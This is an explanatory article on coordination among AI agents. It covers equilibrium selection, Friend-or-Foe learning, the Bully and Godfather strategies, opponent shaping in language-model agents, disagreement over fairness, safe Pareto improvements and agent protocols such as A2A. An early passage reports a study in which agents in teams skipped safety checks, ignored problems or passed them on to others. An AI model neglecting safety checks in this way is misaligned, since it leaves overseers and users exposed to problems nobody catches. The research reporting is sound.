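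The clinic results have a different explanation. Teams of Opus 5 agents did better without messages than with them, since the agents could already share information through patient notes. Many patients missed out because agents offered them a later appointment or another alternative to a same-day visit. Stricter booking instructions, plus instructions to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 team's score from 70.5% to 95.3%. The gap between teams and coordinators therefore doesn't measure equilibrium selection alone.

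*Aligning AI Teams* (2026), by Srinivasan and colleagues, found a related problem in teams whose agents share a goal. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked for safety problems less than single agents did, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. The study attributes much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a task to the others. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification did.

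A simple game shows why this can be an equilibrium selection problem. Suppose that every agent gets 5 if at least one of them checks for problems, and that checking costs 1. For each agent, there is an equilibrium in which only that agent checks. If the agents can't agree on who should check, they may end up in the symmetric equilibrium, where each checks with the same probability. With two agents, each checks 80% of the time and nobody checks 4% of the time. With sixteen, each checks only about 10% of the time and nobody checks 18% of the time. Naming a lead selects one of the better equilibria. The game is only an illustration, since agents may also neglect checks for reasons unrelated to incentives.

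### Adding a selection rule to teams of language models

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *DICE* that teams of language models often fail to beat a single strong model, and that a core reason is the lack of a rule for selecting among equilibria. A team could work by splitting a task into parts or by debating it, but not if one agent splits the task while another expects a debate.

Their theory shows that the losses from reaching a worse equilibrium grow linearly with the number of rounds. Suppose that two equilibria differ by Δ in total payoff, and that from some point on the agents end up in the worse one with probability at least p in every round. Over the next T rounds, they lose at least pΔT on average compared with the better equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, where Δ is 4, hunters who end up with Hare 10% of the time lose 400 over 1,000 rounds. The argument is little more than arithmetic,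 and it assumes that the agents keep choosing the worse equilibrium. Whether language models do so has to be tested experimentally.

DICE adds a bonus for randomness to each agent's objective, with a weight τ that controls how random the agent is. Each agent then chooses better actions more often, but never with certainty. Xie and colleagues proved that if τ is large enough relative to how strongly the agents affect one another, the game has exactly one equilibrium in which agents choose this way.

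However, that equilibrium may be a poor one. In the driving game, if driver 2 keeps left with probability q, driver 1 keeps left with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(2q − 1)/τ)).

If τ is above ½, the only equilibrium has both drivers toss a coin, so they crash half the time. In the Stag Hunt with τ = 1, the only equilibrium has each hunter choose Stag about 20% of the time. A smaller τ allows better equilibria, but there can again be several. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their condition for uniqueness can be too conservative for language models, and treat it mainly as a guide to design.

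DICE has two versions. DICE-PC learns how to prompt models without changing them, and DICE-FT also trains the models. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE-PC scored 4.3 percentage points higher on average than other prompting methods, and DICE-FT scored 8.5 points higher than other training methods. These gains suggest that the approach is useful, but they don't establish that the agents settled on a single convention or that doing so caused the improvement.

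## What happens when the counterpart is not cooperative?

An uncooperative counterpart may be adversarial or selfish. An adversary tries to make the agent lose, even if that lowers its own reward. A selfish counterpart pursues only its own reward, so whether it harms the agent depends on the game. Friend-or-Foe value iteration has no label for a selfish counterpart.

Chicken separates the two. In the version used earlier, whose payoffs are also Greenwald and Hall's, both drivers get 6 if they swerve and 0 if they stay on course. If only one swerves, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose the counterpart knows what the agent will do and replies according to its own aims. The agent then gets the following:

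| Agent's policy | Friend | Selfish counterpart | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Always stay | 7 | 7 | 0 |

If the agent swerves, the selfish counterpart and the adversary both stay, the selfish counterpart to earn 7 and the adversary to hold the agent to 2. If the agent stays, the selfish counterpart swerves because 2 is better than 0, while the adversary stays and accepts a crash.

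### What the Foe policy guarantees

Suppose Foe-VI has converged to the values V₁, and π is the strategy it has computed for each state. If agent 1 follows π from any state s, its expected discounted return is at least V₁(s), whatever the other agents do.

The proof starts from the constraint in the linear program. In every state s, and for every action a₂ of the opponent,

Σ π(a₁) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) ≥ V₁(s).

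Each Q-value is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Whatever the opponent does in the first state s₀, therefore,

V₁(s₀) ≤ E[r₀ + γV₁(s₁)].

The same inequality holds in s₁, so we can replace V₁(s₁) with the next reward and the state after that. After k steps,

V₁(s₀) ≤ E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁] + γᵏE[V₁(sₖ)].

The values are bounded, so the last term shrinks to zero as k grows, and what remains is the agent's expected return.

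The proof doesn't use the opponent's rewards, so the guarantee holds in general-sum games too. It also holds if the opponent knows π (though not the action drawn from it), remembers everything that has happened, randomises, or consists of several agents acting together.

*Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) states that the policy computed from the limit of the minimax update is optimal against a worst-case opponent, so no other policy guarantees more. Using memory doesn't raise the guarantee either. For zero-sum games with a fixed number of steps, *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) notes that there is always an equilibrium in which neither player uses the history, even when both may use all of it.

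The guarantee concerns the average return, so a single run can still return less than V₁(s). It also depends on accurate values. If the first inequality fails by up to δ in some states, the average return can fall short of V₁(s) by up to δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the shortfall can reach 1.

### Why Friend has no such guarantee

A Friend agent's action earns the computed value only if the opponent plays one particular reply. The Friend update uses only the highest Q-value, so it doesn't account for the opponent's other replies. In Chicken, a Friend agent stays because it expects 7, and it would still stay if the payoff for a crash were changed from 0 to −1,000. Two Friend agents therefore crash, however low that payoff is.

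A Foe agent that swerves with probability p averages 2p if the other driver stays and 6p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − p if the other swerves. The first average is always lower, so the agent maximises its worst case by always swerving, which guarantees it 2. A counterpart that can predict this will stay and earn 7, leaving the agent with only its guaranteed 2 instead of the 6 it gets against another Foe agent.

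The prisoner's dilemma shows that a Friend agent doesn't necessarily cooperate. In the version in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001), two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A Friend agent's highest possible payoff is 5, so it defects and expects its partner to cooperate. Two Friend agents therefore each expect 5 but get 1. Two Foe agents also defect and get 1 each, but they expect that payoff.

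An agent that maximised the joint reward would cooperate, since mutual cooperation yields a total of 6 and one-sided defection only 5. The Friend agent assumes that its counterpart will help it maximise its own reward rather than the joint reward, so it defects.

Greenwald and Hall found a more striking example in a small zero-sum soccer game, where a player who carries the ball into the wrong goal scores for the other side. Friend-Q learned to hand the ball to its opponent because it assumed the opponent would then score for it. Foe-Q learned to randomise, as in Littman's soccer game, and ordinary Q-learning didn't converge.

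### When predictability invites exploitation

In soccer and matching pennies, a player gains by guessing the other's next action, so Foe-VI randomises. It doesn't need to in zero-sum games where the players take turns. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha's *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* constructs deterministic policies with the security guarantee for these games.

A deterministic policy can look strong until someone sets out to beat it. One of the policies Littman trained with ordinary Q-learning in 1994 won 76.3% of its soccer games against a hand-written opponent, while the two minimax-Q policies won only 48.1% and 53.7%. But the Q-learning policy won no games against a challenger trained to beat it. Littman attributed its success against the hand-written opponent to luck, because its defence happened to suit that opponent perfectly.

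Recent deep-learning policies have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers froze each trained policy in a two-player game and trained an exploiter against it. The exploiter eventually won more than half its games against policies from every method tested. Policies trained with an opponent were mostly harder to exploit than one trained alone. *Reinforcement Learning* concludes that none of the methods came close to a Nash equilibrium, but a win rate above one half shows only that they didn't reach one exactly.

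Exploitation is harder to define in cooperative games, because a partner can always ruin the task. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage when it also goes against the partner's own interests. In one of their examples, a partner has an action that gives the agent −1 whatever the agent does, so preparing for that partner teaches the agent nothing useful.

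Lauffer and colleagues therefore restrict the attacker to policies that would be a best reply to at least one possible partner. They trained such an attacker against a fixed policy for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The fixed policy scored 240 with its training partner and 4.6 with the attacker. It had learned a convention in which both cooks move around each other clockwise, but the attacker moved counterclockwise. Either direction would have worked if both cooks had used it, as in the driving game, so a well-meaning stranger could have caused the same failure by accident.

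Training against such attackers can help. In a coin-collecting game where the agents couldn't see each other's positions, a policy trained by self-play scored 0.98 in training and 0.16 against the more effective of two attacks. A policy trained with one of Lauffer and colleagues' methods scored 0.93 in training and 0.84 against the same attack.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that retraining against known attackers didn't adequately protect agents in games with several parties.

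### When predictability works as a commitment

A predictable agent can have an advantage against a selfish counterpart. In Chicken, if the counterpart knows that a driver will stay on course, its best reply is to swerve. The predictable driver then gets a payoff of 7, whereas an unpredictable driver might crash.

Littman and Stone's Bully strategy is designed for a counterpart, the follower, that learns the best reply to whatever Bully does consistently. For each of its own actions a₁, Bully finds the reply a₂ that gives the follower the highest reward. It then always plays the a₁ that gives Bully the highest reward when the follower replies this way. In Chicken, Bully gets 2 if it swerves, because the follower then stays, and 7 if it stays, because the follower then swerves, so it always stays.

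If several replies are equally good for the follower, Littman and Stone recommend assuming the one that is worst for Bully. Unlike Friend and Foe agents, Bully needs the follower's rewards as an input.

Bully never randomises, so it would lose every round of matching pennies to a follower that had learned its choice. Commitment helps only if the follower's best reply also benefits the leader.

The second strategy, Godfather, relies on threats. It looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security values, and starts by playing its half of the pair. If the counterpart plays the other half, Godfather cooperates again in the next round. Otherwise, it plays the strategy that holds the counterpart to its security value. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action.

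In Chicken, Godfather's target outcome is that both drivers swerve. A counterpart that stays on course gets 7 instead of 6, but Godfather then stays on course in the next round. To restore cooperation, the counterpart must swerve alone in that round and get 2 instead of 6. It gains 1 in the first round and loses 4 in the next, which is worthwhile only if its discount factor is below ¼.

Littman and Stone tested both strategies against Q-learning agents over 30,000 rounds. The table shows each type of player's average payoff against a Q-learner that remembered its own last action. In all three games, the payoff was 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In Chicken, cooperating means swerving. Assurance is a form of stag hunt.

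| Game | Another Q-learner | Bully | Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 1.66 | 2.85 | 2.81 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.95 |
| Chicken | 2.87 | 3.37 | 2.95 |

In Assurance, Bully always cooperates and the learner comes to cooperate too, so a predictable leader helps both players reach the better equilibrium. In Chicken, Bully gets almost the full 3.5 for staying while the other swerves, falling short only because the learner sometimes explores. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully can do no better than defect, since a follower defects against any fixed action.

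A threat also requires a counterpart that can recognise it. Godfather averaged only 1.38 in the prisoner's dilemma against a Q-learner with no memory, because that learner couldn't connect the punishment with its previous action. Littman and Stone point out that a player may therefore benefit from convincing a leader that it is too unsophisticated to be worth threatening.

### When two leaders meet

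Two Bully agents in Chicken both stay, crash and get 0 in every round, because neither learns. *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, a set of slides by Stone and Littman, summarises the result as "overpowers others, but loses to self". The outcome is the same as with two Friend agents, although Bully models its counterpart as selfish.

A Friend agent can successfully bully its counterpart by accident. In Chicken, it always stays on course, so a counterpart that learns a best reply will swerve. The Friend agent then gets the payoff of 7 it expected, although the counterpart swerves to avoid a crash, not to help.

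Whether to commit in Chicken therefore depends on the counterpart. A driver who always stays gets 7 against a counterpart that yields and 0 against an adversary or another Bully. A driver who always swerves gets 2 against a counterpart that stays. Suppose some counterparts always stay, and the rest yield to a driver who stays but exploit one who swerves by staying themselves. Always swerving then gets 2 against all of them, so always staying is better on average if more than two sevenths of them would yield.

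Two Godfather agents do better in Chicken, because both start by swerving and neither has a reason to punish the other. But they can face the selection problem in games with more than one acceptable pair. In the driving game, "left, left" and "right, right" both give each driver more than its security value of ½. If one Godfather aims for the first and the other for the second, each will treat the other's opening move as a refusal and start punishing the other.

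A Bully and a Godfather do badly against each other. In the first round of Chicken, Bully gets 7 and Godfather gets 2. Godfather then punishes Bully by staying on course, but Bully never changes its behaviour, so both get 0 from then on. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to punish with less loss to the punisher. The method chooses behaviour that hurts the other player enough to deter it, while maximising the punisher's own score, assuming the other player gives a best reply. It still relies on the other player to respond to the punishment.

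### Commitments that others have to learn

A commitment has no effect on a counterpart that doesn't know about it, but an agent can build a reputation by taking the same action repeatedly. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* covers the standard economic model, in which one long-lived player faces a series of short-lived ones. If the long-lived player always takes the action it would most like to commit to, the others eventually expect that action and play their best reply. If it is patient enough, its losses before then hardly matter.

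A leader can also shape its counterpart's incentives without fixing its own action. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) studies strategies that let one player enforce a relationship between the two players' payoffs. For example, a player may be able to ensure that both get the same payoff. A selfish counterpart can then raise its own payoff only by raising the other player's too, which gives it the incentives of a friend, but an adversary could still lower both.

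Language models can also learn to lead. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents, a learner and a shaper, to play repeated games. Both were based on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The learner updated after every 20-round episode to increase its own reward. The shaper updated only after the learner had completed five episodes, so training rewarded it for play that changed the learner's later behaviour in the shaper's favour.

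In Chicken, two ordinary learners settled on one of the two deterministic equilibria, and which one varied between runs. When a learner played against a shaper instead, it moved towards the outcome that favoured the shaper. Shapers also exploited learners in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, so an agent that keeps adapting isn't necessarily safer than one with a fixed policy. Shaping also improved coordination in the stag hunt and in a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma. The experiments used a small model with no written reasoning, so they show that shaping is possible but are weak evidence of how well it would work on stronger models.

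### Can an agent learn who is a friend?

An agent can't tell from its own rewards whether its counterpart is friendly. Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with three games that look identical to the row player, whose payoff is listed first in each cell.

| Joint action | Opposed interests | Common interests | Mixed interests |
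|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4 |
| a, d | 1.0, 0.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.0 |
| b, c | 0.0, 1.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 1.0 |
| b, d | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.6 |

Friend and Foe agents both play a in all three games. A selfish counterpart replies with d in the game with common interests and with c in the other two. The agent can therefore recognise common interests from the reply, but it can't tell opposed interests from mixed ones. Trying b wouldn't help, since the counterpart would still play c. An offer to play b only as long as the counterpart plays d could distinguish the two, because accepting would raise the counterpart's payoff from 0.4 to 0.6 if interests are mixed but lower it from 0.7 to 0.3 if they are opposed.

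*Analysis of Soft Friend or Foe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in Multiagent Environment*, a thesis, uses the correlation between two agents' returns to place the counterpart somewhere between friend and foe. In three simple grid worlds, the method converged faster than both Friend-or-Foe and ordinary Q-learning, but its returns were only as good as those of Friend-or-Foe.

The correlation between agents' payoffs is an imperfect measure of their intentions, because it depends on how they play. If both drivers in Chicken choose at random, their payoffs have a correlation of about 0.24, which suggests a weak friend. If they switch between the two deterministic equilibria, the correlation is −1, which suggests a foe, even though their interests have not changed.

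Pedro Ortega and Shane Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, define friendliness by how the environment reacts to the agent's strategy. Let U(z) be the payoff the agent can expect if the environment chooses z, and P₀(z) the probability of z by default. The environment then chooses z with probability

P(z) ∝ P₀(z) · e^(βU(z)).

The environment shifts towards choices that help the agent when β is positive, and towards choices that hurt the agent when β is negative. When β = 0, the environment doesn't react. Friend and Foe are the extremes, where β goes to plus and minus infinity respectively.

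In the driving game, suppose the agent keeps left 90% of the time and the other driver by default chooses each side equally often. With β = 5, the other driver keeps left about 98% of the time, and with β = −5, only about 2%. But if the agent tosses a coin to choose its side, the other driver keeps left half the time whatever β is, so an agent that randomises to protect itself may learn nothing about its counterpart's attitude.

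A single biased strategy isn't enough either, because a driver who nearly always keeps left may have learned to do so in Britain. The agent has to change its own strategy and see whether the other driver follows, which is risky if the other driver is an adversary.

A selfish counterpart has no fixed place on this scale. In Chicken, it helps an agent that always stays and hurts one that always swerves, so the sign of β changes with the agent's policy. *LOQA* (2024) instead models the other agent as a learner that is more likely to choose actions with higher Q-values for itself. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a coin-collecting game. This assumption suits a selfish counterpart, but an agent relying on it would mispredict an adversary that ignored its own reward.

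An agent can also try to act without labelling its counterpart a friend or foe. M-Qubed, an algorithm by Crandall and Goodrich, doesn't have to be given the other players' payoffs or the type of game. It learns how its actions affect its later rewards, starting with optimistic estimates of those rewards, and moves towards its security strategy if compromise fails.

Crandall and Goodrich proved that M-Qubed's average payoff in a repeated one-state game eventually reaches at least its security value, whoever the other players are. When two copies played each other, they approached the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over their security values. In Chicken, that solution is for both to swerve. M-Qubed's security guarantee is weaker than Foe-VI's because it applies only in the long run. M-Qubed may lose a good deal while it learns whether its counterpart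 will compromise, whereas a Foe agent with accurate values has its guarantee from the first round.

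## Can agents from different developers settle on the same equilibrium?

When two companies train agents separately and release them into the same market, each company's choice of agent is a move in a game between the companies. Each company's payoff is the long-run reward its agent collects, which depends on the agent the other company deploys.

This larger game usually has many equilibria. The folk theorems show that if players are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for almost any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. The players follow a plan that yields those payoffs and punish anyone who departs from it.

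### Equilibrium agents that fail together

Suppose the agents repeatedly play Chicken with the payoffs used earlier. Company 1's agent swerves until the other agent stays on course, and then stays on course forever. Company 2's agent stays on course in odd rounds and swerves in even ones, but if its partner ever stays on course in an odd round, it too stays on course forever.

Each agent plays its part of an equilibrium. Two agents of the first kind get 6 each per round. An agent of the second kind and a partner that takes the even rounds average 4.5 each. Departing from either plan doesn't pay if the discount factor is at least 0.2, because the punished driver can get no more than 2 per round. But the two companies' agents do badly together:

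| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swerves | Stays, taking its turn | 2, 7 |
| 2 | Stays, as punishment | Swerves, giving agent 1 its turn | 7, 2 |
| 3 | Stays, as punishment | Stays, taking its turn | 0, 0 |
| 4 onwards | Stays, as punishment | Stays, as punishment | 0, 0 |

From round 3 on, each agent gets less than the 2 it could guarantee itself by swerving. If the payoff for a crash were -1,000 instead of 0, each would lose 1,000 per round. So a company can't show that its agent is safe by checking that it plays an equilibrium strategy.

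Companies that agree on what is fair can still build agents that play different equilibria. If both companies favour taking turns but each gives its own agent the odd rounds, the agents crash in round 1 and punish each other from then on.

### Agents with different prior beliefs

Agents may also start from different beliefs about what others privately know or can do. The standard theory of games with private information assumes that all players start from the same probabilities, called a common prior. There is no particular reason to expect agents trained separately by different companies to share one.

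Suppose one agent demands something that another agent, the target, values at 3, and threatens to cause the target damage of 10 if it refuses. Some threateners can bind themselves to carry out a threat, and others can only bluff. Bluffers lose nothing by making the threat, so the target can't infer from it which kind of threatener it faces. The target should give in if it thinks the probability that the threat is binding is above 0.3.

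The threatener, which can bind itself, puts this probability at 0.5 and assumes the target does too, so it expects the target to give in and commits to the threat. But the target puts the probability at 0.2, so its expected loss from refusing is only 2. It refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat. With a common prior of 0.5, the target would have given in, and with a common prior of 0.2, the threatener would have foreseen the refusal and not committed itself.

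The agents could each report a probability and use the average, but the target would gain by understating its own. A more promising option is for the developers to agree in advance on a formula that turns public data into a probability.

### Why not agree in advance, or build one agent?

Companies that can coordinate on equilibria and priors could instead deploy one joint agent, or design two agents to match exactly. But a single agent is a single point of failure and concentrates power, so there are reasons to want several. Companies may also be able to agree on a few principles without foreseeing every situation their agents will face.

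A second objection is that equilibria and priors describe the problem too narrowly, because the underlying difficulty is that an agent doesn't know how its partner will behave. If even one of the two agents knew this, it could adapt, and the outcome would usually be tolerable. On this view, research that assumes optimal agents may produce solutions that fail with real ones. Defenders of the formal approach reply that it shows the problem remains even when every agent reasons perfectly, and that they would distrust a solution that didn't work in that case.

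Equilibrium selection seems to be a special case of not knowing one's partner, but an agent can know a great deal about its partner and still get the equilibrium wrong. It is also hard for both agents to have complete beliefs about each other, because each agent's beliefs would have to include the other's beliefs about it. A common prior resolves this circularity, but the developers then have to choose the prior.

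### Disagreement about what is fair

Companies may also want different equilibria. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study bargaining problems, in which several equilibria are Pareto-optimal (no outcome is better for one agent without being worse for another) and the agents' owners prefer different ones. Their main example is an uneven version of Battle of the Sexes, with a choice between two concerts:

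| | Agent 2: Bach | Agent 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A developer can select an equilibrium with a welfare function, which scores how good an outcome is for the agents together. Maximising the total payoff selects Bach, where the total is 5, compared with 4 for Stravinsky. Maximising the payoff of the worse-off agent selects Stravinsky, where that agent gets 2, compared with 1 for Bach. Maximising the product of the payoffs selects a shared coin toss between the two, which gives the agents 3 and 1.5 on average.

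If the payoffs were (3, 2) for Bach and (2, 3) for Stravinsky, a fair coin toss would be acceptable under every impartial welfare function. Welfare functions can also rule out unreasonable demands. For example, no impartial welfare function would rank an equilibrium worth (1, 11) above one worth (15, 10), although both are Pareto-optimal. But in the uneven game, reasonable welfare functions conflict.

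Suppose agent 1 follows the total-payoff rule and agent 2 the equal-payoff rule. Both rules are deterministic and the companies have published them, so each agent can predict that agent 1 will play Bach, agent 2 will play Stravinsky, and both will get 0 in every round. Agent 1 could get 2 by giving way, or agent 2 could get 1 by giving way instead. But if both give way at once, they swap actions and still get 0. They need another rule for who gives way, and a company whose agent is known to give way encourages others to insist on their own choice.

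### Experiments with conflicting rules

In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, agents played this game repeatedly. Each agent learned one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes a partner for defecting. Some agents used the total payoff as their welfare function, and others subtracted a penalty for inequality from it. The table gives their average payoffs over 40 training runs.

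| Welfare functions | Agents trained together | Agents trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Both total payoff | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Both inequality-averse | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| One of each | Not applicable | 0.00, 0.00 |

Separate training did almost no harm when the agents used the same welfare function, but they got nothing when they used different ones. This happened even when each agent used the function that favoured its partner, so generosity alone isn't enough to make them cooperate.

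Agents can disagree in this way even when no one gives them a welfare function. The draft also tested LOLA, which, like Meta-MAPG, takes the partner's learning into account. Most training runs ended near (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2), the outcomes the different welfare functions would select. Agents averaged 2.69 and 1.34 with their training partners, but only 1.30 and 0.70 with partners from other runs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, LOLA agents from separate runs cooperated.

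In the concert game, the agents didn't punish each other for a mismatch, because it benefits nobody and so they didn't treat it as defection. They did punish each other in a second game, where two agents collect coins on a grid. The agents can collect some coins only by stepping on them together. Taking only these coins maximises the total payoff but benefits one agent more. A rule that values equality lets the other agent sometimes take a coin for itself. An agent that cared only about the total could mistake this for defection and retaliate.

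### Accepting more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues propose giving each agent a list of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one of them. If its partner appears to follow a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its list instead of punishing. It still punishes actual defection.

The table shows the results in the coin game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and a score of 1 is the best possible outcome under one of the two welfare functions.

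| One agent accepts | Other accepts total payoff | Other accepts inequality-averse | Other accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The pair that scored 0.12 improved to 0.69 or 0.91 when one of its agents became flexible. Swapping the two rules raised the score to 0.92, probably because each agent then conceded more than its partner demanded, so neither had anything to punish.

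Flexibility has a price, because a flexible agent ends up on a stubborn partner's terms. The earlier draft shows this with a simple protocol for the concert game. Both agents announce their lists and use a rule drawn at random from the overlap. If there is no overlap, each insists on its favourite. Agent 1 can list only the total-payoff rule or both rules, and agent 2 can list only the inequality-averse rule or both:

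| | Agent 2 lists its favourite | Agent 2 lists both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 lists its favourite | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Agent 1 lists both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

The choice of lists is a game of Chicken, so the protocol has only moved the selection problem from concerts to lists. In the driving game, by contrast, an agent never loses by announcing that it will accept either side, since its payoff is the same whichever side they both use.

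This trade-off is hard to avoid. If an agent's policy is part of an equilibrium, a partner can do no better than to play the other part. If the agent offers partners more than this when they insist on other terms, they have a reason to insist, and the agent's policy is no longer part of an equilibrium.

The experiments also make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The agents knew each other's rewards and chose between two welfare functions that the researchers had supplied. Real companies might misreport what they want, and they have many more notions of fairness to choose from.

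### Making disagreement less costly

Companies that can't agree on an equilibrium may still be able to improve every outcome their agents could reach. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert and fear a war if both insist on annexing it. Each country delegates the decision to a representative. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves both countries at least as well off, however the representatives would have played the original game.

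*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, and player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never concede by choice, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. But conceding produces a combined payoff of 8, while no other outcome produces more than 6.

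The two sides sign a binding agreement before playing. Their agents will choose "dare" or "swerve" only as tokens, which will determine the real actions and a payment from player 1 to player 2.

| Tokens | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and receives 3 |
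| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and receives 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and receives 4 |

Every new payoff is half the original plus 2.5. This doesn't change which action is better against any given strategy, so the agents have no reason to play the token game differently from the original. Neither side is worse off, whatever the agents would have done. The two sides can therefore sign without agreeing on which equilibrium to expect.

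The agreement doesn't select an equilibrium, so both agents may still dare. It also relies on enforceable commitments and on the agents treating the two games as equivalent. Agents based on language models might not treat them as equivalent, since the names of the options can affect their choices.

A game may also have several safe Pareto improvements that favour different players, so the two sides have to bargain over which to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games for each size from three to nine actions per player. In these games, allowing payments made improvements more common and larger but tended to make this bargaining harder.

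*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to agents that are programs and can respond to each other's code. If their default actions would lead to an inefficient outcome, the programs renegotiate to one that is better for both. In the concert game, two programs whose default choices would not match could toss a shared coin instead.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They tried to make agents respond to a harmless threat exactly as they would to a harmful one. For example, a rival might threaten to burn $100 of its own money, where it could have threatened to spend the $100 on adverts attacking the agent's owner. If the agent takes both threats equally seriously, the rival can bargain just as effectively with the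 harmless one, and the owner loses nothing if the rival carries it out.

In 101 scenarios, explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning and a three-step method both worked much better. In the three-step method, the model detects a harmless threat, translates it into the harmful equivalent and responds to the translation in a fresh context. This method had the fewest side effects. The tests used older models such as GPT-4 and measured only how the threatened agent responded. For the approach to work in practice, the rival would also have to believe that the agent cares about both threats equally.

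### Do shared protocols include a selection rule?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes miscoordination between agents with the same goals from conflict between agents whose goals only partly overlap. According to the report, better communication should reduce miscoordination, since one agent can announce its plan and the others have no reason to ignore it, but conflict may persist or even worsen as agents become more capable. The report discusses bargaining solutions and symmetry principles as ways to single out an equilibrium, but warns that methods that require everyone to use the same learning algorithm are unlikely to help when self-interested companies build the agents.

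Tests of current language models fit this distinction. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that models negotiating a sale easily reached agreements, but seldom ones that were both efficient and fair. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests models on games with safety risks, pairs of different models scored 6 points lower on average than pairs of identical ones. Most of that loss fell on the most cooperative models.

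Agents from different companies increasingly share a way to communicate. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025, and its first stable version followed in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations support the protocol, including direct competitors. An agent publishes a card describing what it can do, and other agents can then send it messages and delegate tasks to it.

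But A2A doesn't specify how agents should choose between incompatible plans. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) notes that the specification doesn't define negotiation, conflict resolution or consensus-seeking. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examined five protocols, including A2A, and found that none had a procedure for voting or otherwise combining the agents' preferences. One of the five had standard messages for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering an offer, which let two agents bargain but don't determine the outcome.

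*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes adding rules on top of A2A that come from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs games to produce good outcomes. It specifies experiments to test this but doesn't report results. In one, two agents divide 100 units of each of two goods that they value differently. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair and yields a total value of 300, while giving each agent the good it values more yields 400.

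Developers could add a selection rule to A2A without changing its core. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) explains that an agent can require an extension that both sides must understand before they interact. Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had yet proposed such an extension for collective decisions. For the two robots at the doorway, an extension could simply let the agent with the lower identification number go first.

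In bargaining problems, companies would first have to agree on which rule to standardise, and each might push for the one that favours it. That may still be easier than settling each dispute as it arises. A company that adopts a rule for thousands of future encounters often can't tell which side its agents will be on, so it has less reason to hold out for a rule that favours one side.
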